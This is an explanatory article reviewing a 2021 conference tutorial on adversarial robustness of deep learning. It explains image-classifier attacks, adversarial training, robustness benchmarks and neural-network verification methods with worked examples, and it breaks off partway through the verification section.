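# The Ruan, Yi and Huang tutorial on adversarial robustness of deep learning (CIKM 2021)

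## What the tutorial was and who it was for

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning: Theory, Algorithms, and Applications* was a conference tutorial on why neural networks fail on slightly altered inputs, how to train networks that resist the alterations, and how to prove that they do. Its presenters, Wenjie Ruan, Xinping Yi and Xiaowei Huang, worked at British universities and prepared several versions in 2020 and 2021. The Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), a meeting for research on data mining, search and databases, accepted the best-documented version for November 2021. Their four-page proposal for that version (Ruan, Yi and Huang, 2021) describes what they planned to teach, which may differ from what they presented.

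The tutorial's subject is adversarial robustness, which Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describe as the study of a model's worst-case performance. Ordinary testing measures how often a model makes mistakes on a sample of typical inputs. A network can make very few mistakes on those and still fail badly on inputs that someone has chosen to defeat it.

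### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a pig. In *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides of a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter showed a network that labelled the photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, the network labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a blog post with the same kind of picture, reports that no pixel value changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is little more than one level of brightness on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice.

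An attacker computes the noise rather than choosing it at random. To train a network, engineers compute how its loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) changes with each parameter, then adjust the parameters to lower it. An attacker can instead compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the input, then adjust the pixels to raise it, leaving the parameters alone. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong.

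In symbols, let x be the input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ the change. Standard training looks for the θ that makes loss(θ, x, y) small on average. The attacker looks for

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where Δ is the set of changes that the rules allow. A robust model is one for which this maximum, and not just the ordinary loss, is small on average.

Researchers usually define Δ with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest size allowed. The L0 norm counts how many features of the input changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the old input and the new one, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The choice of norm matters because the same change can be tiny in one norm and large in another. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each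 between 0 and 1. If an attacker moves every value by 0.005, the change measures only 0.005 in L∞ and about 1.9 in L2, but 150,528 in L0, which is the maximum. If the attacker instead turns a single value from 0 to 1, the change measures 1 in all three norms, which is the largest possible change in L∞ and the smallest possible in L0.

A claim of robustness therefore holds only for a stated norm and budget. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter in the notes that accompany the 2018 tutorial, warns that a model trained against changes within one norm will not work well against a completely different kind of attack. It adds that the set people care about, all the images that a human would judge to look reasonably the same, is extremely hard to characterise. Mądry and Kolter also list rotations and shifts of the image in their slides as changes one might allow.

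Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, including its parameters, to compute directly whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of an online image-recognition service would. According to Mądry and Kolter, keeping the parameters secret gives little protection, because an attacker can send the service many queries and use the answers either to build adversarial examples or to reconstruct a copy of the model.

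### The presenters and their four runs

Ruan, a senior lecturer in data science at the University of Exeter, had written a doctoral thesis on tracking elderly people's movements at home without wearable devices. Ruan's relevant work by 2021 was on software testing for neural networks and on reachability analysis, which computes the range of outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Yi, a lecturer in electrical engineering at the University of Liverpool, came from information theory and studied generalisation, or why a network that fits its training data also works on new data. Huang, a reader in computer science at Liverpool, led a group on the verification, validation and interpretability of neural networks. Huang's 2017 paper on safety verification was among the first in that field and had 623 citations by August 2021, by Ruan and colleagues' count.

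Ruan and Huang already belonged to one line of research. Kwiatkowska (2018), who co-authored Huang's 2017 paper and Ruan's 2018 paper on reachability, presented both as steps towards a single automated framework for verification. In the month of the CIKM tutorial, Huang (2021) gave a talk to a different audience, *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning*, on formal verification, statistical evaluation and safety assurance. Of the three, Yi had the background most relevant to defence, but the proposal does not assign parts to speakers.

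The presenters listed three earlier runs besides the one they were proposing.

| Conference | Date | Title | Presenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDM 2020 (data mining) | 17–20 November 2020 | Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning | Ruan, Yi, Huang |
| IJCAI 2021 (artificial intelligence) | 21 August 2021 | Towards Robust Deep Learning Models: Verification, Falsification, and Rectification | Ruan, Elena Botoeva, Yi, Huang |
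| ECML/PKDD 2021 (machine learning and data mining) | 13–17 September 2021 | Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning | Ruan, Yi, Huang |
| CIKM 2021 | 1–5 November 2021 | Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning | Ruan, Yi, Huang |

The IJCAI run is the best documented. The conference programme, IJCAI's *Tutorials* (2021), lists it as tutorial T18, from 10:00 to 16:00 Montreal time, with all four names. AIhub's *What’s coming up at #IJCAI2021?* (2021) gives the same number and title.

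The evidence that the tutorial ran at ICDM 2020 is the presenters' own list. The proposal dates that run to 2021 in its opening rationale but to 2020 in two later passages. The 2021 date is almost certainly a slip, because its footnote gives the same web link as the 2020 entry in the list. The location is also doubtful. The presenters wrote Sorrento, but Leung (2020), in *IEEE ICDM 2020*, had told prospective tutors in July that the pandemic might move the conference online, and another tutorial at the meeting, ICDM's *Bias in Personalized Rankings* (2020), was advertised as online.

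The presenters are also the only source for the tutorial's appearance at ECML/PKDD 2021, though a library record of the workshop proceedings, *Machine learning and principles and practice of knowledge discovery in databases* (2021), confirms the conference's dates and online format. Ruan and colleagues wrote that the tutorial had "already appeared" there, but they took their citation counts on 22 August, three weeks before the conference opened, so the phrase was premature. The CIKM organisers did accept the tutorial, since its description is on pages 4866 to 4869 of the proceedings.

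### How the call shaped the document

Much that looks odd in the proposal, including the citation counts and the long list of rivals, makes sense as a response to the CIKM 2021 call for tutorials, which Lipani (2021) circulated in April. Proposers had until 30 June to submit at most four pages, with an abstract, an outline, a list of references, a short biography of each presenter, and a statement of audience, prerequisites and benefits. They also had to list earlier presentations of the same or a closely related tutorial and explain the similarities and differences in up to 150 words for each. The organisers warned that a tutorial was not a place to promote one's own research. They planned live webinars with online discussion because the conference was virtual.

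CIKM tutorial proposers had to specify either a half day (three hours plus breaks) or a full day (six hours), but the published proposal does not give a length. This makes the syllabus hard to judge, because three hours would allow only a few minutes for each of some two dozen named methods, while six hours would leave time for worked examples. The IJCAI version had a six-hour slot, but it also had a fourth presenter and a different title, so the CIKM version may have been a different length.

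The presenters only partly met the demand for comparison. They compared their plan with five tutorials by other people, but listed their own three earlier runs separately without saying what had changed, although two had the same title as the CIKM version. They also described their tutorial as "fundamentally different" from existing ones just after naming examples that included their own.

### Audience, goals and syllabus

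Ruan and colleagues addressed data-mining and AI researchers and engineers, and had in mind especially people who build safety-critical systems for health data, malware detection or the diagnosis of disease. They assumed no knowledge of adversarial robustness, only a basic knowledge of deep learning and of statistical pattern classification. They hoped that the audience would

- become aware that deep learning models are vulnerable;
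- understand why the vulnerability exists and how to evaluate a model's robustness;
- know how to train a robust model.

The prerequisites look light for the verification part, because several of its methods come from constraint solving and program analysis. A data-mining engineer with a basic course in deep learning may never have studied either.

The planned syllabus began with failures in computer vision, language processing, medical systems and autonomous driving. The block on attacks covered six methods in detail and briefly covered text, audio and three-dimensional data. The block on defence focused on adversarial training, in which the model learns from worst-case altered inputs found during training, then turned to how robustness relates to generalisation. The last block, on verification and validation, covered proofs that no change within a set limit alters a network's decision on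 a given input. It also covered software testing for networks and ways to estimate how reliable a system would be across all the inputs it would meet in operation.

The content list puts attack first, then defence, then verification. The rationale is consistent with this order, since it places adversarial training, a defence, in "the second part". In the comparison with other tutorials, however, attack is Part I, verification Part II and defence Part III. The IJCAI version started with verification, followed by falsification (the search for inputs that break the model) and then rectification.

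Going straight from attack to defence is a short step for a learner, because adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. It also gives the learner a reason to study verification. The 2018 notes, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, show adversarial training on images of handwritten digits cutting the error rate under attack from 71% to 2.8%, then immediately warn that someone may later invent a stronger attack, which helps a student see why a proof would be useful.

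The same notes give a reason to put verification second. They describe three ways to compute or bound the worst loss an attacker can cause. A local search finds a bad input, which gives a lower bound on that loss. An exact method computes it, and a relaxation replaces the network with a simpler problem to give an upper bound. All three could in principle be used for training, although the exact method is far too slow. Students need to know about upper bounds before they can follow how to use them to train a provably robust network. This order also matches the learning goals, which put evaluation before training.

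The content list's order, with defence before verification, seems better for the syllabus that Ruan and colleagues listed. Little in the defence block depends on the verification methods, but the reliability estimates at the end of the verification block draw on generalisation, which the defence block introduces.

### Was it "more comprehensive"?

Ruan and colleagues called their tutorial "more comprehensive" than its predecessors, chiefly because it went beyond attacks to verification. That claim is hardest to support against Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, given at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2018. Mądry and Kolter had already promised an emphasis on verification in their abstract, NeurIPS's *Adversarial Robustness*, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledged. The rationale for the later tutorial also shares a phrase with that abstract, "widespread vulnerability of state-of-the-art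 deep learning models". But Ruan and colleagues argued that they would cover newer attacks and more kinds of verification, adding approximation and global optimisation to constraint solving, and would treat defence with a different emphasis.

The argument fails on approximation, because the relaxations in the 2018 notes are approximation methods, and the notes include code that passes intervals of possible values through a network layer by layer. *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness* (Gu, 2021), a set of course slides based on the 2018 tutorial, also has separate headings for verification by combinatorial optimisation and by convex relaxation. Global optimisation does look like a real addition, and so do software testing and reliability estimates, though Ruan and colleagues did not mention those two in this comparison. The claim to newer attacks is half right. Mądry and Kolter had shown that rotating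 and shifting an image is enough to fool a vision model, but they had not shown this for the more flexible spatial distortions named in the 2021 syllabus. They also covered data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, but the 2021 content list does not include it.

Ruan and colleagues were harsher about a tutorial given at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018 and 2019, writing that it did not cover verification "at all". But the 2019 schedule, AAAI's *Adversarial machine learning tutorial* (2019), lists two items on certified and provable defences, which pair a training method with a proof of robustness. Those items shared a single hour with poisoning attacks and defences against them, so it would have been fair to say that the tutorial barely covered verification. Ruan and colleagues also wrote that the fundamentals of adversarial examples were missing,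 but the schedule gives an hour to attacks on deep networks, including spatial transformations, and possible defences.

The comparison omits the most similar tutorials, which Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research offered in 2020 to the signal processing and computer vision communities. The combination of attack, defence and verification was therefore not new in 2021. Chen (2020), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning models*, named them as the three pillars of the subject, and the outline for ECCV (2020) gave each its own part.

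Verification was less familiar to data miners. At KDD, the leading data-mining conference, the outline of a 2020 tutorial listed attacks, defences, graph data and a software library, and Xu and Li (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, offered three hours on attacks, defences, theory and the same library. Neither description mentions verification. The CIKM tutorial filled a gap for attendees by treating verification as a main subject, which is a better argument for it than the comparison its presenters wrote.

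## Attacks and adversarial training

Ruan and colleagues' syllabus lists six attacks: L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the Carlini–Wagner attack, a black-box attack they called ZeroAttack, spatial transformation and universal attacks. L-BFGS, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner all use the model's gradients to find a small change to one image. ZeroAttack works without access to the model's internals, spatial transformation distorts the image instead of adding noise, and universal attacks apply the same change to many images.

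### Finding a small change to one image

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation routine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used it to look for the closest image to x that a network would give a chosen wrong label l. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where r is the change, and adjusted the constant c until the network answered l. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet about half of them still got the right label. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

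Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. It moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), the presenters' own survey, gives the same formula but describes the step as going against the gradient, which could confuse a learner. An attacker goes against the gradient only when aiming for a particular wrong label, to lower the loss for that label.

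A linear classifier shows why the step works. Suppose the classifier has weights (2, −1, 3) and a bias of −0.6, and chooses the positive class when the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is

2(0.5) − 1(0.2) + 3(0.1) − 0.6 = 0.5.

If the positive class is correct, the attacker wants a lower score. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best move is to lower the first and third features by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. The new input, (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), scores 0.8 − 0.3 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the class flips. The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3). The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore 0.5/6, or about 0.083. Of the eight ways to move all three features by 0.1, only this one flips the class, so choosing directions at random would rarely work.

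If a linear model has n features and weights of average magnitude m, an attack that changes each feature by no more than ε can move the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly.

Later evidence on this explanation is mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that a network's score for the wrong label rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses more of a network's linear pieces than a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have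 similar slopes, in which case the linear explanation would be a useful approximation.

FGSM is fast but often makes larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change, with a better function to minimise. For a target label t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before conversion to probabilities. The function f is positive while any other label scores higher than t, so lowering f moves t toward the highest score. The constant κ sets how far the attacker wants t's score to exceed the others. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. They chose c by binary search. Their L0 and L2 attacks succeeded every time on three image collections,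 with 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best published attacks.

### Attacks without gradients, noise or a particular image

The reference for "ZeroAttack" is Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*. As a black-box attack, AutoZOOM has to estimate the gradient, which it does by changing the input slightly and measuring how the model's output scores change. This technique is known as zeroth-order optimisation. An earlier attack, ZOO, did this one pixel value at a time, with two queries for each. A full gradient for a photograph with 270,000 values would then take more than half a million queries. AutoZOOM instead changes all the values at once in a random direction u, and estimates the slope in that direction as

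(f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β,

where f is the quantity that the attacker wants to lower and β is a small number. It also searches over a much smaller pattern, which a decoder expands to the size of the image. On 50 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, this cut the average number of queries before the first success from 2.2 million to about 13,500. The success rate rose from 76% to 100%. Tu and colleagues warned that inefficient black-box attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.

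Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moved pixels instead of adding noise. Their attack computes a flow field, which gives each pixel a small displacement, and blends neighbouring pixel values to produce the new image. A person may see no difference, but the L∞ distance between the two images can be large because slightly shifting a sharp edge greatly changes the pixel values along it.

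A universal attack uses one change to fool a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea, but the syllabus cites the presenters' own extension, by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*. Their method, GUAP, combines a universal flow field with universal noise. It works as follows:

1. A generator network takes random numbers as input and produces a flow field and a noise pattern.
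2. GUAP scales the flow field to a distortion limit τ and the noise to an L∞ budget ε.
3. It applies both to a batch of training images and shows them to the target network.
4. It adjusts the generator to raise the target's average loss, and repeats.

Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of one plus each image's loss before averaging. Otherwise a single badly misclassified image could dominate the average, and training would do little to make the generator fool the classifier on the rest. With τ = 0.1, neighbouring pixels can shift relative to each other by at most about a tenth of a pixel, which is hard to see except where it bends straight lines.

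The table shows the share of test images on which each attack fooled the target. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and VGG19 and GoogLeNet are image-recognition networks.

| Attack | ε | τ | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | ImageNet, VGG19 | ImageNet, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 0.04 | none | 66.6% | 83.78% | 90.37% |
| GUAP, noise only | 0.04 | 0 | 84.25% | 94.80% | 90.60% |
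| GUAP, less noise plus distortion | 0.03 | 0.1 | 86.86% | 97.00% | 94.42% |
| GUAP, same noise plus distortion | 0.04 | 0.1 | 89.59% | 99.24% | 97.82% |

The noise-only row is the fairest comparison with earlier work, because GUAP's other versions can also move pixels. In that row, the gain over earlier work was large on VGG19 but negligible on GoogLeNet. The abstract gives GUAP's best result on CIFAR-10 as 90.9%, but the highest figure in the results is 90.09%, on a third network. Distortion did greatly reduce the training data the attack needed. With one training image per class, the strongest version still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 95% of ImageNet test images.

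The changes also transferred between networks, but unevenly. Between GoogLeNet and VGG19, the success rate was 93% in one direction and 32% in the other, though the paper's text and table caption contradict each other about which was which. The targets were ordinary networks, so these numbers do not measure how well GUAP would do against adversarially trained ones.

### Training on the worst case

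Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry and colleagues used this min-max problem to unite attack and defence. The attacker solves the inner maximisation for each image, and training solves the outer minimisation over the parameters.

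In the linear example, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The attack lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.1, which raises the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), from 0.47 to 0.74. The drop in score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on the worst case discourages any weight that helps the attacker more than it improves accuracy.

Adversarial training of a deep network requires approximating the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on original and altered digits. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, because random changes rarely line up with the weights.

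But a single gradient step can miss the worst case. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making the budget 16 times as large barely helped the attack, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

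Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Keep it within the valid range too.
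5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection in step 4. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.) With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value can reach its limit in four steps, and later steps can bring it back if the gradient changes sign. For adversarial training, one runs PGD on each batch of images, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the results, and then attacks the next batch with the updated network. Ten PGD steps mean eleven gradient computations per update instead of one, which makes the method expensive.

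Adversarial training usually costs some accuracy on ordinary images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that trade explicit by splitting the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of original images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

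min over θ of the average of [ loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(pθ(x), pθ(x + δ)) ].

Here pθ(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such sets differ. The loss term trains the network to label original images correctly, and the KL term trains it to give the same answer after the worst allowed change, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it puts more weight on robustness.

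TRADES won the final round of a robustness competition at NeurIPS 2018. TRADES and PGD training are still used as baselines, for example in the adversarial-training task of *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods.

### Why the syllabus stressed generalisation

Ruan and colleagues planned to introduce FGSM and PGD training only briefly and to give more of the defence block to generalisation. A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail under attack on new ones. On this problem they cited *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018).

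A made-up example shows why. Suppose each input has 10,000 features. In each feature, the first class averages +1 and the second −1, or the reverse, with noise of standard deviation 5. A learner who has seen one example from the first class can use its values as the weights of a linear classifier. Those weights are mostly noise, but the weak signals in the 10,000 features add up, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right. The average score in favour of the correct class is about 10,000.

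An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,000, so the classifier fails almost every time. Noise in the weights tends to cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of it. If the learner averages 25 examples, most of the noise disappears from the weights, the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is nearly always still correct.

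Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a setting like this one, every learning method needs more training examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. One example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

Unlabelled data can help with adversarial training. The KL term in TRADES does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that adds unlabelled images and uses an ordinarily trained network to label them. The syllabus also included semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data.

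The other defence in the syllabus was regularisation, which steers training towards simpler or more stable networks. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Lipschitz regularisation limits the Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. In the linear example, this constant is 6 for input changes measured in L∞, and dividing the score of 0.5 by 6 gives the smallest successful budget, 0.083. A lower constant with the same score would therefore mean more robustness. Shrinking all the weights and the bias together would not help, because the score would shrink too.

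The presenters' own contribution was weight-correlation regularisation, from Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks*. For an ordinary layer, they defined weight correlation as the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which is high when many neurons respond to the same pattern. They derived an upper bound on generalisation error (error on new data) that rises with this correlation, and used the correlation to rank trained networks by that error more accurately than existing measures did. Penalising correlation during training reduced the error. These results concern ordinary new data, and while they make it plausible that the penalty also helps against attacks, they don't show that it does.

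### Defences that only appear robust

The proposal's 47 references do not include Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, which is a serious gap because the tutorial was supposed to teach people how to evaluate robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences and found that seven made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. A learner who knew only how to run FGSM or PGD might have concluded that all seven were robust.

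The syllabus included Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they had designed to test a defence called defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, with both networks' raw scores divided by a large constant, the temperature. When users later run the second network without that division, its scores are so large that the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and many gradient attacks fail. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the raw scores, succeeded 100% of the time. The proposal does not say whether the presenters planned to discuss the defence's failure.

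Some warning signs are easy to check:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although it has less information.
- One step does better than many.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the budget is large enough to erase the image.

*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing system, looks for masked gradients and for gaps between white-box and black-box results before it runs its main tests.

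Adversarial training can fail in a similar way. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 kept 84.89% accuracy on ordinary images but had 0% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. At 4/255, the same method gave 61.58% robust accuracy. Even without such a collapse, measured robustness depends on the attack used. Another network in the paper scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

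### Robust accuracy in 2026

The usual scoreboard is RobustBench, which tests published models with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026. The best results were:

| Images | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
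| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For comparison, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists an error rate of 54.2% under PGD for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, or a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The best figure has risen by almost 30 points since then, even though the test is now harder. Still, a change too small for most people to notice makes the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify nearly a fifth of the images, in addition to the 6.4% it gets wrong without any change. The four leading models and the newest entries on the scoreboard all date from 2024, so the scoreboard may not reflect later work.

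Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget and 8.5 on ImageNet.

These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an attack that changes only a few pixels and compared it with sAA, an existing test of the same kind. Across the CIFAR-10 experiments, the new attack fooled the models on 455 images where sAA had failed, and sAA fooled them on 263 where the new attack had failed. Using either test alone would therefore have overestimated the models' robustness.

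## Verification of a network's robustness

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one. A tiny network shows how an attack can miss. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so y is the distance of x from 0. Suppose someone claims that y never exceeds 0.5. A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 never moves, because the two neurons' slopes cancel there. It therefore misses violations such as x = 1, which gives y = 1.

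Larger networks have the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 test problems, some of which contain counterexamples that the designers made hard for PGD to find. The best program found counterexamples in 45 of the 60, while a simple baseline that searched with PGD found none.

Verification aims to prove that no allowed input breaks a property, or to find an input that does. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer. The syllabus by Ruan and colleagues lists three families of methods, which are constraint solving, approximation and global optimisation. Each can be tried on the tiny network by checking the property that y stays at or below 1.5, which is true.

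### Constraint solving

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If x is positive or zero, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) automates this argument. Let v be the number that enters a neuron and z the number that leaves it. For each neuron, the encoding adds a variable t that must be 0 or 1, a large constant M, and four constraints, which Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, also showed in a talk:

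z ≥ v, z ≤ v + M·t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ M·(1 − t).

The constraints force z = v when t = 0 and z = 0 when t = 1. The solver then looks for values that meet every constraint and make y greater than 1.5. Two neurons give four combinations of t. Two of these allow only x = 0, and the other two are the cases above. None allows y to exceed 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

Reluplex first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the link between v and z, which might give x = 0 and z = 1.6 for the first neuron. This breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex tries to repair it by raising x to 1.6, which is outside the allowed range. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when such repairs keep failing.

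Both methods are sound and complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. However, n neurons that can be on or off can produce 2ⁿ combinations, so running time can grow exponentially. Rounding is also a problem in practice. The developers of SHERLOCK, another verifier, found wrong answers from Reluplex that may have come from its floating-point arithmetic.

### Approximation

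Approximation methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest is interval arithmetic. In the tiny network, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. Since 2 is above 1.5, the result is inconclusive. The range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be large.

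The three tools in the syllabus reduce this error in different ways:

- AI2 borrows abstract interpretation from program analysis. Besides intervals, it can use shapes such as zonotopes, which describe several neurons in terms of shared variables and so keep some of the connection between them.
- MaxSens cuts the input range into cells and calculates how far the output can move from its value at the centre of each cell. On the tiny network, two cells, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, are enough to lower the limit to 1.
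- DeepSymbol, from *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), which Huang co-wrote, keeps formulas as well as ranges. If x lies between 1 and 2, intervals put ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, but formulas cancel to give exactly 0.

All three methods are sound because they can only overestimate the range. They are not complete, since the overestimate may include bad outputs that no input produces. Splitting can make such methods complete for ReLU networks, because once the program has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear and needs no approximation.

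### Global optimisation and DeepGO

DeepGO, the main method in the third family, treats the network as a function to sample. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, based it on the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how far the output can move between samples. If w is the quantity of interest and a and b are neighbouring samples, then between them

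w ≤ (w(a) + w(b))/2 + K·(b − a)/2.

For the tiny network, K = 1. Samples at −1 and 1 give a limit of 1 + 1 = 2, which doesn't settle whether the property holds. Adding a third sample at 0, where y = 0, gives a limit of (1 + 0)/2 + 1/2 = 1 on each half, which proves the property.

DeepGO searches for a minimum, and finds a maximum by reversing the sign. With one input it works as follows:

1. Evaluate the network at both ends of the range.
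2. For each gap between neighbouring samples, calculate the lowest value that K permits. Drawn as a graph, these limits look like the teeth of a saw below the true function.
3. Evaluate the network at the lowest point of the saw, which lies at (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K).
4. Take the saw's new lowest point as the lower bound and the lowest output so far as the upper bound. Stop if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise return to step 3.

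Each new sample lies more than tolerance/K from its neighbours, so the search must end. With K = 10, a range from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the search needs at most about 200 samples. The number of neurons affects only how long each evaluation takes.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches:

min over x₁ of [ min over x₂ of [ … min over xₙ of w(x₁, …, xₙ) ] ].

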